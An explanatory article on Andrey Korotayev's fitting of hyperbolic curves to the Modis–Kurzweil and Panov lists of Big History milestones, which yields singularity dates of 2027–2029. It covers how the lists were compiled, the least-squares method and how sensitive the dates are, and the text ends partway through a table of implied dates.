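# Korotayev's reanalysis of the Kurzweil, Modis and Panov milestone series and their singularity dates of 2027–2029

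## Korotayev's claim and the mathematics behind it

Korotayev's reanalysis is a mathematical study of how quickly major turning points have followed one another in the history of the cosmos, life and humanity. Andrey Korotayev, an anthropologist and economic historian at HSE University in Moscow, published it as *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He fitted the same kind of curve to two lists of these turning points, or milestones, that other people had compiled. One curve becomes infinite in 2029 and the other in 2027. He compared them with a curve of the same form that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted to world population in 1960. That curve becomes infinite in late 2026. Korotayev concluded that a simple regularity has described the growth of complexity on Earth for billions of years, and that the late 2020s are more likely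 to fall at the start of a long slowdown than to bring a leap in the speed of technology.

The study belongs to Big History, a field that treats the past from the Big Bang onwards as one story. The International Big History Association defines the subject as "the integrated history of the Cosmos, Earth, Life, and Humanity", a definition that Korotayev and LePoire cite in *The Singularity in Big History*.

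Theodore Modis, a physicist working in Geneva, compiled the first list and published it in 2002 and 2003. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, reused it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), so the list is called the Modis–Kurzweil series. It has 27 milestones, from the Milky Way to the internet. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, presented the second list in 2003 without knowing of the first. The Panov series has 20 milestones, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

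For both lists, Korotayev used the macrodevelopment rate, which is one divided by the number of years between one milestone and the next. If two successive milestones are 50 years apart, the rate is 0.02 milestones per year. The population curve, by contrast, describes the number of people alive.

| Series | Quantity fitted | Exponent | Date at which the curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
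| Modis–Kurzweil | milestones per year | 1.003 | 2029 |
| Panov | milestones per year | 1.01 | 2027 |
| World population, 1–1958 CE | number of people | 0.99 | 2026.87 (13 November 2026) |

Korotayev was more impressed by the exponents than by the closeness of the three dates. In a footnote he writes that he would not take such similar dates too seriously, since "there is a very high degree of coincidence here".

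Korotayev had already shown the 2029 fit in his 2017 slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*. The full article followed in the *Journal of Big History* in autumn 2018. In 2020 it became *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, the second chapter of *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures*, a Springer volume that Korotayev edited with David LePoire. The chapter's abstract adds that the population curve holds only up to the early 1970s, a qualification missing from the 2018 abstract. A further reprint, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025), has the same three dates and exponents.

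### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 100 years grows exponentially. It reaches 2 after one century, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 25, with each taking half as long as the one before. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … approaches 200 but never passes it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the first 200 years, so the quantity has no value at year 200. In year 175 it stands at 8, while the exponential one has reached about 3.4. In year 199 it stands at 200, and the exponential one at just under 4.

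The second pattern is hyperbolic growth, and its formula is short:

y = C/(t* − t)

Here y is the growing quantity, t is the year, and C and t* are constants (both 200 in the example). As t approaches t*, the singularity date, the denominator shrinks towards zero and y grows without limit. After t*, the formula gives negative values, which make no sense for a number of people or a rate of milestones. So any real quantity that has followed a hyperbola must stop following it before t*.

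In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the quantity, so doubling the quantity doubles the rate. In hyperbolic growth, the rate is proportional to the square of the quantity, dy/dt = y²/C, so doubling the quantity quadruples the rate.

For the Modis–Kurzweil series C is 2.054, which Korotayev rounds to 2 to show what the equation implies. Around 1829, with 200 years left until 2029, the rate was 2/200, or one milestone per century. In 29 CE, with 2,000 years left, it was one per millennium, and two billion years ago it was about one per billion years. The rate rises tenfold whenever the remaining time falls to a tenth. The same arithmetic gives one milestone every five years in 2019 and two a year in 2028, each on the scale of the invention of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, but Korotayev does not take this result literally.

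### The fit and how it looks on a graph

A hyperbola is one case of a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Korotayev fitted the general form y = C/(t* − t)^β, which leaves the exponent β free. Halving the remaining time doubles the rate if β is 1 and quadruples it if β is 2. The method did not force β to be near 1, which is why he found the exponents more striking than the dates. The fitted exponent for the Modis–Kurzweil series exceeds 1 by only 0.003, which makes little practical difference. Between the first milestone in the series and the one dated to 1950, the fitted rate rises more than a hundred-million-fold, and the extra 0.003 changes that rise by about 6 percent. Korotayev drops the extra 0.003 and keeps the simple hyperbola.

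He found the constants by least squares, a standard method that picks the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the data points. He measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). R² is 0.9989 for the Modis–Kurzweil series and 0.9991 for Panov's.

For comparison, Korotayev also fitted an exponential to the Modis–Kurzweil series, and its R² is only 0.2755. An exponential has a single doubling time, and one that suits the first several billion years is far too long for the last few thousand. At its upper end, the fitted exponential gives about 7 milestones per million years, or one every 140,000 years, but the list has several within the last thousand. The poor fit rules out one steady exponential running from the Milky Way to the internet, but we learn little from it about how the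 hyperbola would compare with other curves that speed up.

A semi-log plot shows the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. It has time on an ordinary scale and the growing quantity in powers of ten, so equal steps upwards represent multiplication by the same factor. Exponential growth appears as a straight line because the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval of time, while hyperbolic growth appears as a curve that bends upwards more and more steeply.

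A log-log plot has both axes in powers of ten. If the horizontal axis is the time left until the singularity date, a hyperbola becomes a straight line, because each tenfold cut in the remaining time brings the same tenfold rise in the rate. Any power law gives a straight line on such a plot, and the slope of the line is the exponent. The exponential is curved on this plot. It is almost flat over the recent past, where even a million years is a small part of its doubling time, and falls steeply in the remote past. Korotayev's milestones lie close to the straight line on the log-log plot but far from the one on the semi-log plot.

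### Kurzweil's "exponential" and his own Singularity

Many readers will know the word "singularity" from Kurzweil, who means something else by it. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes the Singularity as a coming period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He writes that growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". He dates the Singularity to 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by then people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

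According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests largely on the trend in computer hardware and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. He did not derive it from a graph of milestones.

Kurzweil has forecast that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can. Korotayev, however, calls his fitted date identical to the one Kurzweil had most recently proposed, and explains in a note that this was a forecast of when humans will become immortal. It is hard to give this match much weight, since the milestone series contains no information about human life expectancy.

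Korotayev's main complaint is that Kurzweil describes the acceleration as exponential throughout his chapter, when his own data follow a hyperbola. The chapter has a log-log graph of milestones that plots the years to the next event against the years before the present, and Kurzweil observes that the points form a reasonably straight line. A few pages later he explains what a mathematical singularity is and draws the curve y = 1/x as his example. Korotayev finds it "enigmatic" that Kurzweil did not notice that the two graphs show the same kind of curve. He argues that Kurzweil would have found the hyperbola, and with it the date of 2029, if he had analysed his own data.

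Korotayev is right about the shape of the curve. A straight line on a log-log plot indicates a power law, and an exponential would have bent. But it was easy for Kurzweil to mistake the curve for an exponential, because the two almost agree near 2005, when he was writing. On a hyperbola, the next doubling always takes half of the remaining time. In 2005, with 24 years to go until 2029, it would take 12 years, and Kurzweil's own estimate that year was that the rate of "paradigm shifts", his term for such turning points, was doubling every decade. The two curves differ more at dates further from 2005. On the hyperbola, a doubling would have taken a century from 1829 and would take only five years from 2019. Kurzweil does allow for faster growth in information technology, in the form of a "double" exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, but this is also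 finite at every date.

The charge that Kurzweil missed a date is less clear-cut, because he had already denied that the graph could supply one. The writer Kevin Kelly had argued in The Technium, an online book in progress, that the mathematical singularity is an illusion, since an exponential has no special point. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that he had never meant a point of infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. He also called it "utterly invalid" to extend the straight line on his log-log graph into the future, and said such graphs served only to show that there had been acceleration.

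Kurzweil's objection is fair for a graph that counts years back from the present. On a logarithmic scale the present lies infinitely far along the axis, so extending the line only produces shorter and shorter intervals before today, whatever today's date is. The objection does not apply to Korotayev's calculation, because he counts back from an unknown end date and estimates that date by fitting the data. One can still doubt his result for other reasons.

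Kurzweil expects technology to speed up enormously, although his curve never becomes infinite. Korotayev's curve does become infinite, yet he expects the pace to slow, as population growth did when it left its hyperbola in the early 1970s. The usual model for growth that slows in this way is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It accelerates at first, passes an inflection point and then levels off towards a ceiling. Its equation is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the growing quantity, r its initial growth rate and K the ceiling. While N is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. The inflection point, where growth begins to slow, comes when N reaches half of K.

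Modis, whose list Kurzweil borrowed, holds that every apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve. A heading in his *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* reads "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves".

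## The two lists of milestones

Modis compiled his milestones to find out whether the complexity of the universe has grown along an S-curve. He suspected that a single law had applied since the Big Bang, and he needed dates for the largest jumps in complexity to test this. Modis (2002) recounts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that his first list of 20 events came from a brainstorming session with colleagues. A logistic curve fit the list well, but critics objected that the choice of events might be biased, so he looked for lists other people had made.

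### How Modis turned thirteen lists into one

Modis settled on twelve lists. One is the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. The others include timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, tables from books on human evolution, and a list that the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer drew up for Modis. The shortest list has 12 entries and the longest, Sagan's, has 47. Modis added a thirteenth list of his own with 25 entries, partly because the others neglected the twentieth century.

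The sources often disagree. Oxygen builds up in the atmosphere 2.5 billion years ago in the Britannica list but only 1.2 billion years ago in Sagan's. Writing begins 40,000 years ago in one list, 6,300 in another and 5,000 in several more. For some lists, including Sagan's and Boyer's, Modis had to supply the exact numbers himself.

Modis combined them by sorting all the dates, 302 by his count, into time bins that widen towards the past. He chose the widths so that each bin would contain one cluster of dates, then used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28 milestones. Bins of this kind also tend to produce milestones that lie further apart the older they are, so the method itself may help to produce the curve.

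A canonical milestone is therefore usually a group of events with an average date. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2022) gives this as the reason some events seem misdated. The asteroid collision that killed the dinosaurs is dated to about 55 million years ago, instead of the 65 million in his own list, because it shares a cluster with other events. The Cambrian explosion, the sudden spread of new animal forms, is dated to 430 million years ago, about 100 million years later than in his own list, because its cluster also contains the first land plants, insects and reptiles.

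Some of the canonical milestones have very little support. The entries for 50 years ago (DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy) and 5 years ago (the internet and the human genome) appear only in the list Modis wrote himself. Another, dated 1,440 years ago, combines the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests. It seems to come from Sagan alone. His list has the same three events at 1,400 years ago, and the other twelve lists have nothing between 675 and 2,000 years ago.

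Sagan's recent dates are a poor guide to the spacing of events. On his calendar, which fits 15 billion years into one year, a second stands for about 475 years. His last eleven entries run from 4,800 years ago to the present in steps of 400 to 500 years, or about one per second. Modis noticed this and warned that Sagan seemed to be filling in the calendar second by second. Removing the entry at 1,440 years ago would merge two gaps of about 1,000 and 900 years into one of about 1,900 years. Panov also has a milestone at around that time, which supports the entry.

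### The assumption of equal importance

Modis needed a way to measure how much complexity each milestone had added. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one:

I = ΔC × ΔT

Here I is the importance, ΔC the added complexity and ΔT the time to the next milestone. He reasoned that a turning point matters more if it changes more and if the world it creates lasts longer before something else overturns it. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, so the added complexity, ΔC = I/ΔT, depends only on the gap to the next milestone. Halving the gap doubles the added complexity.

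This is a strong assumption. In the Modis–Kurzweil series, 570 million years separate the first multicellular life from the Cambrian explosion, and 125 years separate the Industrial Revolution from modern physics. The assumption therefore implies that the Industrial Revolution added about 4.6 million times as much complexity as multicellular life did. That figure is just the ratio of the two gaps, since nobody measured the complexity of either milestone.

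Modis defends the assumption of equal importance by saying that he kept only the most important milestones, and that these must be comparable in importance. He cites Pareto's rule, by which 20 percent of the milestones would account for 80 percent of the complexity. The rule does not seem to support him, because it describes very unequal distributions, in which the top items tend to differ greatly from one another, as the fortunes of the richest people do. Modis himself calls equal importance an approximation and lists it among the sources of error that his statistics leave out.

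Korotayev does not need the formula for importance because he works with the number of milestones per year. But he still counts every milestone as one step, whether it is the first flowering plants or the combination of the Second World War, the transistor and nuclear energy. He therefore keeps much of the assumption that milestones are equally important.

### How the list reached Kurzweil and Korotayev

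Modis published a more popular version, *The Limits of Complexity and Change*, in *The Futurist* in 2003. Kurzweil took the canonical milestones from that article for one of the graphs in *The Singularity Is Near*. He left out the Big Bang and began with the Milky Way, which reduced the 28 milestones to 27.

The same chapter has another log-log graph of milestones, whose series Korotayev found "a bit more convincing". However, he could not trace the source of its data to reconstruct the dates, whereas Modis had printed all of his dates. Choosing Modis's series was therefore sensible, but it means that the date of 2029 comes from the series Korotayev found less convincing.

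### Panov's twenty revolutions

Panov presented his list in November 2003 at a seminar of the State Astronomical Institute in Moscow. He did not compile it by averaging other people's lists. He calls its entries "phase transitions" or "biospheric revolutions" and numbers them from 0 to 19. In most of them, a new form of life or society replaces an old one. For example, oxygen-breathing organisms displace those that oxygen poisons, mammals succeed the dinosaurs, and farming replaces foraging.

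Nearly all of Panov's entries also mark the start of a period that geologists, archaeologists or historians already recognise. The Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras each begin with one, as do several divisions of the Stone Age, the Middle Ages and the modern period. His list therefore depends heavily on how scholars had divided the past.

Panov used 30 sources for his original 2005 paper in Russian. Eighteen are works by Russian scientists, nine are Russian translations of Western works, and three are Western works in English. Modis used only English-language sources, one of them a translation from French. Korotayev compared the two bibliographies and found no source in common.

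Panov's English paper, also from 2005, has a longer bibliography that includes four articles from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis had also used. Korotayev therefore took the dates from the Russian paper, for what he calls "the purity of experiment". He also asked both men about their work, and neither had known the other was compiling such a list. Panov first read Modis's article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him.

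Panov's list may be less independent of the population curve. One of his sources is a 1996 work by the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza, which Korotayev cites in his article as evidence that world population grew hyperbolically. Panov had probably come across the idea of hyperbolic growth in human history before he drew up his list, though this does not show that he chose his events to match Kapitza's curve.

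### How far the lists agree

The table pairs the ten entries from each list that most resemble each other, so it makes the lists look more alike than they are as a whole. The "Axial Age" is the philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries of the Buddha and the Greek philosophers.

| Turning point | Modis–Kurzweil series, years before 2000 | Panov series |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 4 billion years ago |
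| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 590–510 million years ago |
| Extinction of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million | 66 million years ago |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 2.0–1.6 million years ago |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Axial Age | 2,437 (about 440 BCE) | 800–500 BCE |
| Printing | 539 (1461 CE) | 1450–1550 CE |
| Steam power and industry | 225 (1775) | 1830–1840 |
| Mid-twentieth century | 50 (1950): DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950: information revolution |
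| Last entry | 5 (1995): internet, human genome | 1991: collapse of the communist bloc |

Korotayev stresses the differences between the lists. The Modis–Kurzweil series has seven more milestones than Panov's, so at least seven have no counterpart there. He finds only one milestone, the origin of life, with the same name and date in both. The lists give different names to their 1950 milestones and different dates for the Cambrian explosion. He also gives four examples of milestones with roughly similar dates and names he calls "distantly similar", including agriculture and the Renaissance.

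Korotayev considers the two series least alike between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where the Modis–Kurzweil series has ten milestones and Panov's has seven. Flowering plants, the first orangutan and the differentiation of human DNA types appear only in the Modis–Kurzweil series. He concludes that the two series look independent for most of the planet's history.

But the lists agree better in this stretch than he allows. Five of Panov's seven entries have a clear partner:

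- the rise of the dinosaurs and other reptiles (210 million years ago for Modis, 235 million for Panov)
- the extinction of the dinosaurs (54.6 and 66 million)
- the early apes (28.5 and 22.5 million)
- the split between the human line and other apes (5.1 and 4.4 million)
- the first stone tools (2.2 and 1.8 million)

In each pair, the older date exceeds the younger by 12 to 27 percent, which is a small distance on a log-log plot. Some of the mismatch also comes from the averaging. Modis and Panov nearly agree on when the dinosaurs died out, since Modis's own list has 65 million years ago and Panov's has 66 million.

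The later entries in the table are similar too. Korotayev writes "≈ Axial Age" next to the Modis milestone on the Greeks and the Buddha, but does not include it among his examples of matching entries. Both lists have agriculture, early states with writing, the fall of Rome, printing, steam power and the middle of the twentieth century, in the same order. The clearest difference in recent times is that Modis has a milestone around 1900, for modern physics, electricity and the car, while Panov has none between the 1830s and 1950.

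Korotayev makes a good case that Modis and Panov did not copy each other or read the same books, which rules out one simple explanation for their similar curves. But both men drew on the same fossil record and much the same conventional outline of the human past, so their lists are not independent measurements of the pace of history. Two textbooks from different countries would both include the Cambrian explosion and the Industrial Revolution for the same reason.

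Korotayev writes that he had "serious doubts" about the work of Modis and Panov, and "lots of complaints" about how they described, selected and dated their milestones. He expects most historians to feel the same. He began to take the lists seriously only after he fitted a hyperbola to each and found the two equations almost identical. But a good fit does not resolve these complaints, because a badly chosen or wrongly dated event can still lie close to the curve.

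### Dating conventions that affect the fit

Modis counts years back from 2000, so "50 years ago" means 1950. Korotayev suspects that Modis drew up parts of the list a few years earlier and never adjusted them, because he cannot otherwise explain the dates of 4,907, 2,437 and 539 years ago. Modis more likely got these dates by averaging those in several lists. The date of 2,437 lies between Sagan's 2,400 and the 2,500 in Modis's own list, and 4,907 lies between Sagan's 4,800 and the 5,000 that several lists give for writing. The date of 539 probably comes from a cluster of events that includes both the Renaissance, at about 500, and gunpowder, at 675. Even if Korotayev is right, a shift of three years would change the gap between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution by only about 1 percent.

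Modis's 2003 article dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago. Korotayev treats this as a misprint for 11,000 and repeats the explanation in his 2025 reprint. It is probably not a misprint, because Modis's later paper still gives 19,200, with the first cities at 11,000, and Sagan's calendar likewise puts agriculture at about 19,000 years ago and the first cities at 12,000. The fit is the same whichever milestone is called agriculture, because the series includes both 19,200 and 11,000.

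Panov often gives a range of dates, and Korotayev uses the midpoint. For the early apes, 25 to 20 million years ago becomes 22.5 million, and for the steam revolution, 1830–1840 becomes 1835. Panov gives wider ranges for the first states, at 4000–3000 BCE, and the Axial Age, at 800–500 BCE. Their midpoints are 2,850 years apart, but the actual interval could be anywhere from 2,200 to 3,500 years.

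Nine of the dates differ between Panov's Russian and English papers, mostly because the English paper replaces a range with a single year or shifts its limits slightly. From the Russian paper to the English one, the midpoint of the Axial Age moves from 650 BCE to 750 BCE and the start of the Middle Ages from 515 CE to 500 CE, which lengthens the gap between them by about 7 percent. The gap between the steam revolution and 1950 grows from 115 years to 120.

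The choice of paper matters more at the end of the list. A milestone has a rate only if another one follows it, so the last entry has none and only closes the final gap. In Panov's series this is the event of 1991, which Korotayev uses to calculate the rate for 1950 but does not plot. Panov's English list stops at 1950 and would give no rate for that year. In the Modis–Kurzweil series, the internet, dated to 1995, closes the final gap. The final gap is 41 years in Panov's series and 45 in the Modis–Kurzweil series, and both depend on which event of the 1990s a physicist writing shortly after 2000 judged to be historic. Without those two events, the latest milestone with a rate would be that of 1900 in the Modis–Kurzweil series and that of 1835 in Panov's.

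## From dates to a rate, and from the rate to a singularity date

Korotayev takes the gap between each milestone and the next and inverts it to get a rate. He then picks a trial singularity date, measures how long before that date each milestone falls, and fits a power law relating the rate to that time. He repeats this with other trial dates and keeps the one that gives the closest fit.

### From gaps to rates

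The Panov series begins with the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, followed by the oxygen crisis, 1.5 billion years ago. The gap is 2.5 billion years, which gives a rate of one milestone per 2.5 billion years, or 0.0000000004 per year. Korotayev assigns this rate to the origin of life, the milestone at the start of the gap. The last milestone in each series has no rate because no gap follows it, so the 27 milestones of the Modis–Kurzweil series give 26 rates, and Panov's 20 give 19.

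Kurzweil plotted the gaps between milestones but did not convert them to a rate. He mentioned an accelerating "paradigm shift rate" in a 2001 essay, but Korotayev complains that he moved on almost at once to another subject. Panov plotted the rate in 2003, a step Korotayev calls "Panov's transformation".

On a logarithmic scale, inverting a number only changes the sign of its logarithm, so Panov's graph is a mirror image of Kurzweil's. The new graph is easier to read because the curve now rises towards infinity, as the textbook hyperbola does. But the inversion adds no information. Without it, the same hyperbola becomes

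gap = (t* − t)/C

which is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity date.

### The search for the best date

For any trial date t*, the time remaining at a milestone is x = t* − t, and the straight line on the log-log plot has the equation

log y = log C − β log x

An ordinary linear regression finds C and β in one calculation, but it cannot find t* this way because t* is inside the logarithm of x. Korotayev therefore has to compare different values of t*.

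If the series follows an exact hyperbola and the trial date t* is correct, the rate multiplied by the remaining time equals C at every milestone. With t* at 2029, this product averages about 2 over the Modis–Kurzweil series and is 1.8 at the 1950 milestone. With t* at 2100, the 1950 milestone has 150 years left instead of 79, so its product rises to 3.3, and the product for 1900 rises to 4. The recent points then lie above the line through the older ones. A date that is too early has the opposite effect. With t* at 2000, the product for 1950 falls to 1.1.

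The choice of t* barely affects the time remaining at the older milestones. Moving it from 2029 to 2100 changes the time remaining at the Cambrian explosion by less than one part in a million. The older milestones therefore largely determine the slope of the line, while only the last few can be used to distinguish one date from another.

The best fits are:

- Modis–Kurzweil series: y = 2.054/x^1.003, with t* = 2029
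- Panov series: y = 1.886/x^1.01, with t* = 2027

Panov had used a different formula on his own list and arrived at 2004.

The R² values, 0.9989 and 0.9991, describe the fit to the logarithms of the rates. A typical rate in either series is about 20 percent above or below the fitted line. R² can still be this close to 1 because the rates in the Modis–Kurzweil series vary so widely, from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years.

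### Why the exponent can be dropped

Korotayev replaces the fitted power law with a simple hyperbola, arguing that an exponent of 1.003 is well within the margin of error of 1, though he does not give the margin. If the singularity date is held fixed, the scatter of the points implies a standard error of about 0.007 for the Modis–Kurzweil exponent and 0.008 for Panov's. Both exponents are therefore compatible with 1, and Korotayev's simplification is reasonable.

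However, Korotayev keeps the old values of C when he drops the exponents, which is slightly inaccurate. The effect is small for the Modis–Kurzweil series but larger for Panov's. At the origin of life, with 4 billion years remaining, an exponent of 1.01 gives a rate 20 percent lower than an exponent of 1. Refitting with the exponent fixed at 1 gives a C of about 1.97 for the Modis–Kurzweil series and 1.67 for Panov's. Korotayev rounds his values to 2.1 and 1.9 and counts their closeness as another similarity between the two series. The refitted values are further apart, as expected, since Modis divides history into more steps.

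C is also the number of further milestones that would fit into the time remaining before the singularity date if the pace stopped rising. At any point in the Modis–Kurzweil series, that number is about two.

### Some points worked by hand

Modis dates writing and the early states to 4,907 years before 2000, and Greek democracy and the Buddha to 2,437. The gap is 2,470 years, so the observed rate is 1/2,470, or 0.000405 milestones per year. The first of these milestones came 4,907 + 29 = 4,936 years before the singularity date of 2029. The simple hyperbola gives a rate of 2.054/4,936, or 0.000416. The observed rate is about 3 percent lower.

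The table repeats the calculation for the last three rates in the series.

| Milestone that opens the gap | Interval, years before 2000 | Gap in years | Observed rate | Years left until 2029 | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and early states | 4,907 to 2,437 | 2,470 | 0.000405 | 4,936 | 0.000416 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 to 100 | 125 | 0.0080 | 254 | 0.0081 |
| Modern physics, electricity, the car | 100 to 50 | 50 | 0.0200 | 129 | 0.0159 |
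| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 to 5 | 45 | 0.0222 | 79 | 0.0260 |

The rate for the Industrial Revolution is within about 1 percent of the curve, but the rate for 1900 is 26 percent above it and the rate for 1950 is 15 percent below it. Both discrepancies result from the date of the 1950 milestone. Moving that milestone to 1960, which is almost as plausible for a group of events that includes Sputnik, would bring both rates within 5 percent of the curve.

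Some of the older points lie further from the curve. Across the list, the product of rate and remaining time ranges from 1.3 at the first stone tools, where the next milestone comes later than the curve implies, to 3.0 at the first mammals and dinosaurs, where it comes sooner.

Korotayev makes the comparison by eye, on a series of graphs that zoom in on the present. The first covers 10 billion years, the next runs from 2 billion to 2.2 million years ago, and the others cover the last 400,000 and the last 12,000 years. The final graph has linear scales on both axes, which makes visible any large errors in the recent rates that would look small on a logarithmic scale. He stresses that the same equation and two constants produce the curve in every graph, both before and after humans appeared.

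### Half of the remaining time

Since the gap to the next milestone is x/C and C is about 2, each milestone in the Modis–Kurzweil series comes when about half of the time left at the previous one has passed. From the invention of writing to the internet, the years left until 2029 run as follows:

4,936, 2,466, 1,469, 568, 254, 129, 79, 34

The steps are uneven. At the milestone marked by the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, 60 percent of the time from the Axial Age to the singularity remained, and at the Renaissance, 39 percent of that was left. Over the whole list, 26 steps shorten the remaining time from 10 billion years to 34 years, so each step divides it by 2.1 on average. Panov's list is sparser, and each of his steps divides it by about 2.65.

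At this pace, the remaining time falls to a tenth, and the rate rises tenfold, every three or so milestones on the Modis–Kurzweil list and every two or slightly more on Panov's. If the remaining time had kept halving after the internet in 1995, the next Modis–Kurzweil milestones would have fallen in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027.

### The exponential alternative

The exponential that Korotayev fitted for comparison is, with rounded constants,

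y = 0.000007 × e^(−0.000000001x)

With more exact constants, it doubles about every 470 million years.

The exponential fits poorly, with an R² of 0.2755. Its rate is about 50 times too low for the Milky Way, almost 400 times too high for the first mammals and dinosaurs 210 million years ago, and about 3,000 times too low for 1950. The hyperbola's rate is never off by more than about half.

### The law behind the curve

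The rule that a hyperbola grows in proportion to its own square follows from its formula in two steps. Differentiating y = C/(t* − t) with respect to time gives

dy/dt = C/(t* − t)²

The hyperbola itself implies that t* − t = C/y. Substituting this into the right-hand side removes the date altogether:

dy/dt = y²/C

Because C is close to 2, Korotayev rounds this to dy/dt ≈ 0.5y² for both series. In 1829, the fitted rate is 0.01 milestones per year and is rising by 0.00005 a year. By 2009, the rate is ten times higher, at 0.1, and is rising a hundred times faster, by 0.005 a year.

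Dividing both sides of the equation by y gives a proportional growth rate of y/C, which equals 1/(t* − t). For the Modis–Kurzweil series, the rate is 0.5 percent a year in 1829, 1 percent in 1929 and 5 percent in 2009.

Conversely, solving dy/dt = y²/C gives the hyperbola, with t* as the constant of integration. The singularity date is the starting year plus C/y, where y is the rate in that year. For example, if C is 2 and the rate is 0.01 in 1829, the rate becomes infinite 200 years later, in 2029. The infinity follows from the squared term, so Korotayev does not have to assume it separately.

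The equation has the form of a positive feedback, in which the pace increases faster as it rises. It does not identify the cause, because the same equation could result from a real mechanism in which each milestone hastens the next or from a list of dates that happens to be spaced this way.

### Where in the interval the rate belongs

A rate calculated from a gap is an average over the whole gap, but Korotayev assigns it to the opening milestone. When the pace is rising, the average is higher than the rate at the start, so this makes C too large. In a footnote to his 2025 reprint, Korotayev reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin, who had helped him with the mathematics. Fomin found that C is closer to 1 than to 2 if each rate is dated to the middle of its gap.

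Dating a rate to the midpoint of the gap reduces the remaining time by half a gap. The rate is one divided by the gap, so the product of the rate and the remaining time falls by exactly 0.5 for every milestone. The average product for Panov's series, which Fomin analysed, drops from about 1.7 to about 1.2. For the Modis–Kurzweil series it drops from about 2 to about 1.5, so Fomin's result applies less well there.

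Korotayev (2023), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, used midpoints himself for a separate list of 13 phases in the early universe. He measures time there forwards from the Big Bang, and the rate of change falls as the universe ages. The fit is y = 0.549/x^0.998, with an R² of 0.999996. Such a close fit is to be expected, because most of the phases last many times longer than everything before them. The midpoint of such a phase therefore falls at about half the phase's length after the Big Bang, and the rate multiplied by elapsed time is about 0.5 whatever the exact dates are. In Korotayev's table, this product stays between 0.5 and 0.7.

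There is also a way to find C without choosing any point in the interval. Panov's own formula is

t* − t = T/α^n

where n is the number of the milestone, T is the roughly 4 billion years since life began, and α is the acceleration coefficient, the factor by which each interval is shorter than the one before. Fomin (2020), in *Сквозная гиперболическая эволюция от биосферы до техносферы*, solves this for n and differentiates, which gives

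dn/dt = (1/ln α)/(t* − t)

This is the hyperbola again, with C equal to 1/ln α. Panov estimated α at 2.67, which makes C about 1.02. In *О взаимосвязи между формулой увеличения планетарной сложности и уравнением гиперболического роста численности*, Korotayev (2020) derives the same expression for C from the growth of world population.

Panov noticed that 2.67 is close to e (about 2.718), the base of natural logarithms. If α were exactly e, C would be exactly 1, and the equation would match the curve y = 1/x that Kurzweil drew to explain a mathematical singularity. Panov left open whether the closeness means anything. It is probably a coincidence, because α is only an average over very uneven steps. In Fomin's table of Panov's milestones since 40,000 BCE, the intervals shrink by factors ranging from 1.2 to 4.2.

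The value of α also depends on how finely the compiler divides history. Leonid Grinin, a frequent co-author of Korotayev's, drew up a list of technological transitions with almost twice as many entries as Panov's for the period since the start of farming. Its α is close to the square root of e, or about 1.65, which would make C about 2. Fomin points out that a more detailed list changes the coefficient but leaves the singularity date roughly the same.

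## How much the dates move when the method or data change

Korotayev's dates of 2029 and 2027 depend on the last few milestones, because shifting the date by thirty years makes almost no difference to the curve a billion years ago. The effect is modest even at the 1950 milestone. Moving the date from 2029 to 2059 lengthens the time remaining from 1950 from 79 years to 109 and lowers the curve's rate there by 28 percent, not much more than the roughly 20 percent by which a typical point misses the curve.

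In a least-squares fit on logarithms, a milestone's influence on the estimated singularity date is roughly proportional to one over the square of the time between the milestone and that date. On that measure, the 1950 and 1900 milestones supply about 92 percent of the information about the date in the Modis–Kurzweil series. In Panov's series, the 1950 milestone alone supplies about 84 percent.

### The date implied by each interval

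On a hyperbola, the time from a milestone to the singularity is C times the interval to the next milestone, so each interval implies its own singularity date. For example, the interval from 1950 to 1995 is 45 years, which multiplied by 2.054 gives about 92 years and a singularity date of 2042. The table lists the dates implied by the latest intervals in both lists, using Korotayev's values of C.

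| Series | Interval | Length in years | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil (C = 2.054) | 1461–1775 | 314 | 2106 |
| | 1775–1900 | 125 | 2032 |
| | 1900–1950 | 50 | 2003 |
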